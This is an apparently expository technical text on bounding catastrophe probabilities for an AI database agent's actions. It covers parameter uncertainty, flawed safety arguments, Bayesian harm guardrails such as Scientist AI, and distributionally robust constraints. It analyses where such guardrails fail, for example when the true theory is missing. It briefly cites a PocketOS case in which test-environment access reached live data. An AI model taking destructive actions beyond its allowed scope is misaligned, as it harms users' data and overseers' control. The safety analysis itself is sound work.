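Estimating the simulator's probability more precisely does not correct errors in the model. The storage system loses records when stress exceeds 5.2. If the real standard deviation of stress is 1.1 instead of the simulator's 1, a loss is eleven times as likely as in the simulator. If it is 1.2, the probability of a loss is 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, more than seventy times the limit.

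### Why small errors grow in the tail

An engineer looking at everyday operating data could easily miss the difference between 1 and 1.1.

| Stress above | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.2% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.014% | 4.4 |
| 5.2 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of exceeding a level t falls roughly in proportion to e^(−t²/(2σ²)). An error in σ therefore changes the exponent by an amount proportional to t². If σ is 1.1 instead of 1, the exponent moves from −0.50 to −0.41 at t = 1, and from −13.5 to −11.2 at t = 5.2. The second change alone multiplies the probability by about 10.

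With 50 measurements of stress, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 10%, so a standard deviation of 1 is hard to tell from one of 1.1. To estimate the probability of loss to within 10%, the assessor would need to know the standard deviation to within 0.36%, which takes about 39,000 measurements.

The probability of loss also depends on the shape of the distribution. Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, it puts 2.4% of values above 2, compared with 2.3% for the normal. But it makes the probability of loss 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is forty times the limit.

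Errors in the parameters don't cancel out across many decisions. *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Gerrard and Tsanakas, 2010) studies decision-makers who control a failure probability by setting a threshold, such as an insurer deciding how much capital to hold. Suppose many companies each aim for a 10⁻⁷ probability of loss. Each measures stress repeatedly, fits a normal distribution, and adds enough capacity to put the point of failure 5.2 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean. Their average true probability of loss would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ with 1,000 measurements each, 6 × 10⁻⁷ with 100, and 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ with 50. The average is too high because underestimating the standard deviation can raise a company's risk to many times the target, while overestimating it can lower the risk by at most 10⁻⁷.

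If stress is normally distributed, the companies can correct for this exactly by using a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 measurements, they would put the point of failure 5.6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 5.2. A Bayesian gets the same answer by averaging over all possible means and standard deviations with a suitable prior. *The predictive discrepancy* (Sweeting and Jewson, 2026) derives priors for other models that bring predicted probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies in repeated use. Its general results are approximations for large samples at a fixed probability level, so they don't guarantee accuracy at 10⁻⁷ with 100 measurements.

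Ignoring parameter uncertainty also has large effects on estimates from real data. *Precision follows the decision* (2026) uses published test results for 98 production lots to estimate how likely each lot is to fail its release test. For 76 of them, the best-fitting parameters gave a failure probability below 1%. When parameter uncertainty was included, a failure probability of at least 25% was plausible for 6 of those 76. In the most extreme case, the best-fitting parameters gave 0.33%, but a probability as high as 69% was consistent with the evidence. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), a study of ocean storms, found a similar bias in simulations, where fits that ignored parameter uncertainty predicted too few very large values.

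### The chance that the argument is unsound

Better parameter estimates don't help if the simulator leaves out a way of losing data. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate is always conditional. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

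P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the storage simulator gives a risk of 10⁻⁷ per action. The assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator is unsound, and that if it is, the risk per action is 1 in 1,000. The second term is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit, and the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

Even if the simulator gave a lower figure, such as 10⁻⁹ or zero, the total would still be about 10⁻⁶. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. In this formula, 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵ give practically the same total, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is larger than both.

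The yearly risk exceeds its limit by a smaller factor than the risk per action does, because an unsound simulator would be wrong about all 10,000 actions at once. If each action then had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss, a loss during the year would be almost certain. The possibility that the simulator is unsound therefore adds about 0.001 to the yearly risk, bringing the total to about 0.002, twice the yearly budget.

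Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways for an argument to fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may be inadequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. If calculation mistakes are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric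 ones. For the database agent, the corresponding mistakes could be assuming that storage faults are independent, using a simulator in which the test environment can't reach live data, and running a script that reads restore times in minutes as hours.

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how common such flaws are. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also suggest, based on the rate of dosing errors in hospitals, that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable. These figures come from other fields, and many flawed papers still reach roughly the right answer, so the figures are only a loose guide to how likely a storage simulator is to be wrong.

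### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating in 2000, some people feared it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

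The analysis had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The cosmic-ray argument did contain a flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if such disasters were common, only people on surviving planets could ask the question. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for the flaw, they got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. The risk was still tiny even though the original argument was unsound, so P(X, given not A) can be very small.

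The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes. The safety analysis gave three arguments in sequence. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

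Ord and colleagues judged this to be much stronger than a single argument, but still not enough. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the second term must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure needed its own argument, and that the safety report hadn't provided one.

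### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Both new inputs are guesses, however. If the assessor changes each 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the risk added by the flaw falls from 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit, to 10⁻⁸, a tenth of it. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are rarely available, but argue that even crude ones show when a tiny estimate should not be taken at face value. Their argument gives the company a good reason to distrust the simulator's 10⁻⁷, but not a replacement to compare with the limit.

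The formula also seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. But the pencil reply compares acting with not acting, whereas the company's chance constraint caps the risk of a deletion even if leaving the old table in place is riskier, perhaps because a full disk could corrupt the live data. To use the reply, the company would have to limit the risk that a deletion adds compared with leaving the table in place.

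A second, independent argument can reduce the guesswork. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For the database agent, the second argument might be that another provider holds a copy of the records and a separate team restores it every night. But the flaws are not independent if both teams worked from the same incomplete list of possible faults.

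Experience also limits how much a hidden flaw can add. Suppose an unsound simulator hides a risk of q per action. The chance of n clean actions in a row is then about e^(−qn), so after such a run the flaw adds about

P(not A) × q × e^(−qn)

to the risk of the next action. If q is large, the clean run would have been very unlikely, and if q is small, the flaw does little harm. The worst value is in between, at q = 1/n, where the flaw adds P(not A) ÷ (2.7n). With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator is unsound, about 3,700 clean actions are enough to bring the addition below 10⁻⁷, whatever q is. The rule of three requires 30 million clean actions for that limit when there is no other argument for safety.

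This removes one of the two guesses, but it only works for flaws that are as likely to show up in the test actions as in live ones. If the storage provider shortens its retention period next spring, no number of clean actions this year will reveal the problem. The simulator's own estimate also has to be well below 10⁻⁷ to leave room for the addition.

### Averaging over rival theories

An assessor who can describe how the simulator might be wrong can treat each possibility as a theory, give it a prior probability, and update that probability on the evidence. Suppose she ends up with these three theories.

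| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that a deletion is catastrophic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate backups: the backups are independent of the live data | 0.98 | 10⁻⁹ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Shared hardware: some backups are on the same machines | 0.0199 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Linked deletion: a delete command sometimes removes the backups too | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |

Adding up the products gives an average of about 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of it comes from linked deletion, the theory she considers least likely.

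*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory. It then picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. Here that theory is linked deletion, so the estimate is 0.01, which is 10,000 times the average and 100,000 times the limit.

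If the observations are independent draws from the true theory, this estimate is provably at least as high as the true harm probability once there is enough data. By then, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other. The rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so that theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no higher than the true theory's, its harm probability can't be lower.

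The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the rule can fail with less. Suppose a fourth theory is true, has a posterior of 10⁻⁶, and makes each deletion catastrophic half the time. Its product is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is smaller than the product for linked deletion, so the rule gives 0.01 when the true probability is 0.5.

An agent's observations also depend on its past actions, so they aren't independent draws. For this case, the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a different rule. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest harm probability among the kept theories. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is at least as high as the true harm probability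 at every step. This holds because the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The choice of δ greatly affects the bound in the example. Suppose the true theory has a prior of at least 0.01. With δ at 5%, α can be just under 0.0005. Linked deletion has a posterior of 0.0001, so the guardrail drops it and the bound is 10⁻⁷, which meets the limit. But a 5% chance that the bound is wrong is fifty times the yearly budget. With δ at 0.1%, α must be below 0.00001, so the guardrail keeps linked deletion and the bound rises to 0.01.

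Both guarantees require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. At PocketOS, this condition would have failed if every theory under consideration had implied that the backups were safe from any single call. When the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the available theories that best predict the data. Their risk estimates can still be far off. For example, standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 predict almost the same ordinary data but give risks that differ by a factor of 11.

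### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small simulated game. The agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, and random noise is added to each reward. The agent starts with 1,024 theories, one for each possible list, and treats them as equally likely. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the game "explodes" and the episode ends, which the researchers count as a death. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps. Seeking high rewards therefore puts the agent at risk of death, much as a company's interest in profit can conflict with safety.

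A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds a cutoff. The researchers compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes at each setting. One averages over the theories, two use the cautious rules, and one is given the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have.

Averaging prevented deaths at low cutoffs, but at higher ones the agent died often and generally earned less than it did with the cheating guardrail. The effect of the rule for dependent data depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the rule used only the leading theories and rarely blocked anything, so deaths were frequent. It blocked almost everything when α was near 0, and the agent rarely died but earned little. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. Although the game violates its assumptions, the rule for independent data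 was about as conservative as the rule for dependent data with a low α.

A high cutoff allowed many deaths even with perfect knowledge. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying within 25 steps is 93%.

The experiment shows the trade-off clearly, but it is an easy test. The true list was always among the 1,024, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the true theory is missing. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee is only informative when α is below about 0.001. Above that, the rule often underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions, and with a large α it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

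### What each rule costs

In the database example, both averaging and the cautious rule for independent data would block the deletion, but they need different amounts of evidence before they allow it. Every clean test deletion multiplies the odds of linked deletion by 0.99. After about 230 clean tests, the average falls below 10⁻⁷. The cautious rule needs about 620, because it keeps using 0.01 until the product for linked deletion drops below the one for shared hardware.

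Running a few hundred extra tests is easy, but a theory that predicts rarer harm takes far more tests to rule out. If linked deletion is replaced with a theory that has a posterior of 0.001 and a harm probability of 10⁻⁵, the average is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, so averaging allows the deletion immediately. The cautious rule gives 10⁻⁵ and blocks the deletion until the agent has completed about 160,000 clean tests. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of blocking as an open problem, since some simple theory that fits all the data may always predict harm from a harmless action.

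Averaging gives a lower risk estimate than the cautious rule, but the estimate depends on the posteriors being right. If the assessor should have given linked deletion a posterior of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the true average is ten times what she calculated. The cautious rule's estimate would be 0.01 in both cases. An assessor who distrusts her probabilities can drop them and require the limit to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set.

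The company can also make this allowance less restrictive by assessing risk over the whole year. Linked deletion would probably cause a loss within the first few hundred deletions, but it can't add more than its posterior probability, 0.0001, to the yearly risk. The three theories together give a yearly risk of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, well within the budget of 10⁻³, even though the first deletion is ten times over its equal share. The company could set aside a tenth of the budget for linked deletion and divide the rest among the actions. This is reasonable only if the company has no easy way to test the theory first.

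### Scientist AI as a risk estimator

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system based on this kind of reasoning. The system, called Scientist AI, would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. It would have no goals of its own, which matters when deciding who should run the estimator.

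Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work out the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train the Predictor, the part that gives probabilities, on data that separates direct observations from reports. A statement on a web page that a provider keeps backups for 30 days would be recorded as a claim from that page, and the Predictor would have to judge whether it was true. The Predictor could answer a question directly or average over possible explanations suggested by another component, the Explainer.

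This design would have problems at a risk limit of 10⁻⁷. If the Explainer suggested theories in proportion to their posteriors, 100 suggestions would miss linked deletion 99% of the time, and the estimate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶. The Explainer would need to search deliberately for dangerous theories, as importance sampling does for dangerous runs. The accuracy argument also relies on more computation bringing the Predictor closer to the right posterior, and on users adding a safety margin for the remaining error. If the Predictor were accurate to within 0.001, that margin would have to be 10,000 times the database agent's limit.

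The proposed guardrail also uses a different kind of limit, withholding an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. For rare events, this limits the ratio between the two risks. Raising a risk from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ counts about the same as raising it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², but the company's limit would allow the first and forbid the second.

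The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to hide a harmful plan. It does not cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computation. It also leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, which is again the problem of the missing theory.

Bengio is developing the idea at LawZero, a Montreal organization that has not yet published a complete system. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets out requirements for preparing the training data but does not give a finished algorithm. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models.

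Existing models have some of the consistency such a guardrail would need. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each possible explanation, and the probability of the event under each explanation. If a model is consistent, its direct estimate for the event should equal the average of its estimates under each explanation, weighted by the explanations' probabilities. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Three other models had larger inconsistencies that persisted when the questions were reworded.

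In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so an assessor could use this check to find unreliable estimates without knowing the true answers. But a consistent model can still be wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency. The true answers were all between 10% and 90%, and Potash treated any answer below 1% as 1%, so the test could not detect a model that confused 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻³.

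## Constraints that hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set

To average over theories, an assessor has to say how probable each one is. If she can't, she can say which distributions she considers possible and let the agent act only when the risk is within the limit under all of them. This requirement is a distributionally robust chance constraint:

P(catastrophe) ≤ ε for every distribution P in the ambiguity set

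*Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) describes the two extremes for the size of the set. The requirement is an ordinary chance constraint if the set contains a single distribution, and it rules out any action that could cause a catastrophe if the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. Most sets lie in between and contain all the distributions within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the nominal model.

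*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces this approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

### A stricter limit under the nominal model

An ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the assessor often needs to work with only the nominal one. Many sets have a perturbed risk level ε′, stricter than the original limit ε, such that any event with nominal probability at most ε′ has probability at most ε under every distribution in the set. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) defines ε′ as the largest number for which this holds for every event. The assessor can then estimate the nominal probability by importance sampling or splitting, as before, and compare it with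 ε′ instead of ε.

The simplest case is a likelihood-ratio set, in which no outcome is more than M times as likely as under the nominal model. Adding up the outcomes that make up the catastrophe gives

P(catastrophe) ≤ M × p₀, so ε′ = ε/M

With M = 2, the true probability could be 2 × 10⁻⁷ when the nominal probability is 10⁻⁷, so the database agent needs a nominal probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸.

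Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the radius is added to the probability:

P(catastrophe) ≤ p₀ + M, so ε′ = ε − M

A radius of 0.001 turns 10⁻⁷ into about 10⁻³, 10,000 times the limit, so even a nominal probability of zero would not be low enough. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) derives the same subtraction for the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Its main example limits the probability of going over budget to 0.2, so a radius of 0.05 would still leave 0.15 for the nominal probability.

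The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to choose proposal distributions, here means the average of log(P/nominal) over draws from P. The worst distribution in the set raises every catastrophic outcome by one factor and lowers every other outcome by another. If q is its probability of catastrophe, then

q ln(q/p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p₀)) = M

With M = 0.01 and p₀ = 10⁻⁷, q is about 1.2 × 10⁻³. This makes the catastrophe 12,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 12,000 is only 9.4, and in the divergence it is multiplied by just 0.0012.

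The chi-squared distance squares the relative change in each outcome's probability and averages the result under the nominal model. This makes large ratios much more expensive:

q = p₀ + √(M p₀(1 − p₀))

A radius of 0.01 gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The next table adds the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities. For this distance, ε′ = (√ε − M)², or zero if M is larger than √ε. The last column gives the number of standard deviations of stress that the system would have to withstand in the storage example, where stress has a normal distribution.

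| Ambiguity set | Highest probability if the nominal one is 10⁻⁷ | ε′ for a limit of 10⁻⁷ | Stress to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 |
| Likelihood ratio at most 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 7.0 |
| Hellinger, radius 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | no finite level |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.01 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³⁷ | 447 |
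| Total variation, radius 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 0 | no finite level |

The differences widen as the limit gets stricter. If the company tightened its limit to 10⁻⁸, the last column would rise from 5.2 to 5.6 for the nominal model, from 7.0 to 7.7 for the chi-squared set, and from 447 to about 1,400 for the Kullback–Leibler set. In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) prove a general version of this result for problems such as deciding how much generating capacity to build. As the limit approaches zero, sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Wasserstein distance or moments lead to exponentially higher costs than the true distribution requires. With suitably chosen divergences, costs are higher by at most a constant or logarithmic factor.

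### Equal radii are not equal amounts of doubt

A radius of 0.01 means something different for each distance, so the table alone doesn't show that the likelihood-ratio set is the best choice. To compare the sets fairly, the assessor can pick one specific way the nominal distribution might be wrong and make each set just large enough to include the resulting distribution.

Suppose she thinks the standard deviation of stress might be 1.1 instead of 1, which would make the probability of loss 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

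| Ambiguity set | Standard deviation of the nominal model | Radius needed | Highest probability of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.046 | 4.6% |
| Hellinger | 1 | 0.067 | 0.46% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1 | 0.0097 | 0.12% |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.023 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Kullback–Leibler set's 0.12% is about a thousand times the risk that worried her. It comes from other distributions in the set, which nearly match the nominal model at ordinary stress levels but put 0.12% of their probability just above 5.2. A set large enough to allow for a modest error in the standard deviation also includes these distributions with extreme tails.

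The likelihood-ratio set gives a far better answer, but only because its nominal model is different. If the nominal standard deviation is 1, no radius is large enough to include the wider distribution, because the likelihood ratio between the two grows without limit. The wider distribution makes a stress of 5.2 about 9 times as likely and a stress of 10 over 5,000 times as likely. The assessor therefore has to center the set on the more pessimistic model.

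Heinlein and colleagues made a similar comparison with 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they searched for the nominal normal distribution that needed the smallest radius to cover all 25. They then calculated the perturbed risk level for a limit of 0.01.

| Distance | Nominal standard deviation | Radius | Perturbed risk level |
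|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.03 | 2.05 | 0.0049 |
| Chi-squared | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Hellinger | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Total variation | 1.59 | 0.24 | 0 |

The Kullback–Leibler level is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which rounds to zero. In this example, the likelihood-ratio set allowed the highest nominal probability for every limit below 0.4. It is also the only one of the five sets for which ε′ stays a fixed fraction of ε as the limit shrinks.

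These levels exaggerate the likelihood-ratio set's advantage because they apply to different nominal models. The nominal probability can be 16 times as high with the likelihood-ratio set as with the chi-squared set, but the nominal distribution is also wider, so extreme values are more common. If the bad event is stress above the system's capacity, the system needs a capacity of about 5.4 under the likelihood-ratio set and about 6 under the chi-squared set.

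### Knowing only the mean and the variance

An assessor may have no nominal distribution at all, only a mean and a variance. A moment set contains every distribution that has them. The highest probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is then given by the one-sided Chebyshev bound,

P(X ≥ mean + t) ≤ variance/(variance + t²)

which *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses to turn a robust constraint into an ordinary inequality. For a limit of 10⁻⁷, t must be about 3,160 standard deviations, compared with 5.2 under the normal model.

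With the actual capacity of 5.2, the bound on the probability of loss is 3.6%. The one distribution that reaches this bound has stress of 5.2 in 3.6% of actions and −0.19 in all the others. Nobody who had seen a few hundred stress measurements would believe this. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann point out that moment sets always include such implausible distributions, which ample data could rule out. But more data can't shrink the set if the assessor uses them only to estimate the mean and variance. Someone who knew both exactly would still need the capacity of 3,160 standard deviations.

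### Moving probability to the failure region

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare this to reshaping a pile of dirt, where the work is the amount moved times the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed, and a Wasserstein set contains every distribution within a distance θ, called the radius, of a reference distribution.

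If all the nominal probability lies at least a distance d from failure, moving a share q of it into the failure region costs at least q × d. The budget therefore gives

P(catastrophe) ≤ θ/d

In the restore-time example, suppose the longest of 10,000 test restores took 20 hours, which is 52 hours short of the 72-hour purge. To keep θ/52 below 10⁻⁷, the radius θ must be below 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ hours, or about 0.02 seconds. The company would have to know the whole distribution of restore times to within an average of about 0.02 seconds per run.

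*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes the worst distribution when the nominal model is the recorded data. This distribution results from moving runs to the point of failure, starting with the closest, until the budget runs out. With a radius of 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, the budget for 10,000 runs is 100 hours. Moving the 20-hour run to 72 hours uses 52 of them. If the next-longest run took 18 hours, the remaining 48 hours are enough to move 89% of its probability to 72 hours. The highest probability of loss is then 1.89 in 10,000.

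Their reformulation follows from this. Sort the N recorded runs by their distance from failure. The robust constraint holds exactly when

(1/N) × (sum of the εN smallest distances) ≥ θ

The left side is the smallest total distance the data must move to put a fraction ε of it in the failure region. If that distance is at least as large as the budget, no distribution in the set can exceed the limit. With 10,000 runs and a limit of 10⁻⁷, εN is 0.001, so the sum is one-thousandth of the smallest distance. The answer therefore depends only on the 20-hour run.

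The formula is more useful when the company is also making a design decision, such as how much spare capacity to buy, because the decision changes every distance. For constraints that are linear in the uncertain quantities, Chen and colleagues turn the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, which has some yes-or-no variables and can be solved with standard software.

### Conditional value-at-risk

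Design decisions of this kind are hard even with one known distribution. Two designs can both satisfy a chance constraint while a design halfway between them violates it, and this makes it difficult for a solver to find the cheapest acceptable one. Planners therefore often replace the probability with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. For a loss Z and a fraction α, it is the average of Z over the worst α of cases, or

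CVaR = minimum over t of [t + (average of max(Z − t, 0))/α]

Let Z be the amount by which stress exceeds capacity, so data are lost when Z is positive. The planner sets α equal to ε and requires the CVaR to be at most zero. This guarantees the original constraint, because if Z were positive in more than a fraction ε of cases, it would be positive in all of the worst fraction ε of cases, and its average over them, the CVaR, would be positive too.

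The replacement is stricter than necessary because it requires the average of the worst cases, and not only the mildest of them, to be at most zero. With normally distributed stress and a limit of 10⁻⁷, the required capacity rises from 5.20 to 5.38. If the chance of exceeding a level x fell only as 1/x³, the capacity would have to be 50% larger. Deo and Murthy prove that, in general, the relative increase becomes negligible for light-tailed distributions and approaches a constant factor for heavy-tailed ones. They also give a simple search that removes most of the increase.

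Hota and colleagues apply CVaR to constraints that must hold over a Wasserstein set. When the constraint is convex in the decision, replacing the probability with CVaR gives a convex program whose solutions also satisfy the original constraint. They also show that the exact robust constraint is a condition on CVaR, applied to each run's distance from failure instead of its loss. The average distance over the fraction ε of runs closest to failure must be at least θ/ε. With a radius θ of 36 seconds and a risk limit ε of 10⁻⁷, that minimum is 100,000 hours, so the storage provider would have to keep deleted data for more than 11 years.

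The agent either carries out a single deletion or doesn't, so there is no design to optimize. The assessor doesn't need CVaR and can compare the highest catastrophe probability under any distribution in the set with the limit.

### Outcomes with zero nominal probability

The Kullback–Leibler, chi-squared and likelihood-ratio sets are all defined by the ratio of a distribution's probabilities to the nominal model's. If the nominal model gives an outcome zero probability, every distribution in these sets does too, whatever the radius. For example, a nominal model at PocketOS might have assumed that the test environment couldn't reach live data. Every distribution in the set would then have given zero probability to losing live data from there.

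The same problem arises whenever the nominal model is just the recorded data. Chen and colleagues consider an assessor who uses such a set to estimate the level that a quantity exceeds with probability ε. No distribution in the set can go beyond the largest recorded value, so the chance that her worst-case estimate is high enough is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With 10,000 records and ε = 10⁻⁷, this chance is 0.1%, and enlarging the radius doesn't change it. A 95% chance requires 30 million records, the same as the rule of three. One remedy, which Chen and colleagues credit to Jiang and Guan, is to smooth the records into a continuous curve. But the result at 10⁻⁷ then depends on the tail of whichever smoothing curve the analyst chose.

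Total variation, Hellinger, moment and Wasserstein sets can include outcomes that the nominal model leaves out. Moving a given amount of probability to a new outcome adds the same total variation distance, however implausible the outcome is. Under Wasserstein distance, the same move counts for more if the outcome is further from the data. This is sensible for restore times but requires a unit of distance. The distance between a token that works only in the test environment and one that also works on live data is unclear. If one changed permission counts as a distance of 1, the bound on the probability is θ, and if it counts as 100, the bound is θ/100. Where there is no natural unit, the assessor would do better to add the dangerous permission to the nominal model with an explicit probability.

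### Choosing the radius

Statisticians can calculate a radius from data, so that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. Rahimian and Mehrotra review many such formulas. For a distribution over m categories, one common choice of Kullback–Leibler radius is

M = χ²/(2N)

where χ² is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With only two categories, loss and no loss, this is 1.92/N.

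Such radii shrink too slowly for tiny limits. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ and the company wants a nominal probability of half that, 5 × 10⁻⁸, to satisfy the constraint. The Kullback–Leibler radius must then be below 2 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 100 million observations. Simple counting would need only 30 million observations, provided none of them is a catastrophe. A total variation radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so getting it below 10⁻⁷ takes on the order of 10¹⁴ observations.

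Wasserstein radii are no better. Ji and Lejeune derived one that depends only on N, the confidence level 1 − α and the largest possible distance D between two outcomes:

θ = (D + 3/4) × (L/N + 2√(L/N)), where L = −ln α

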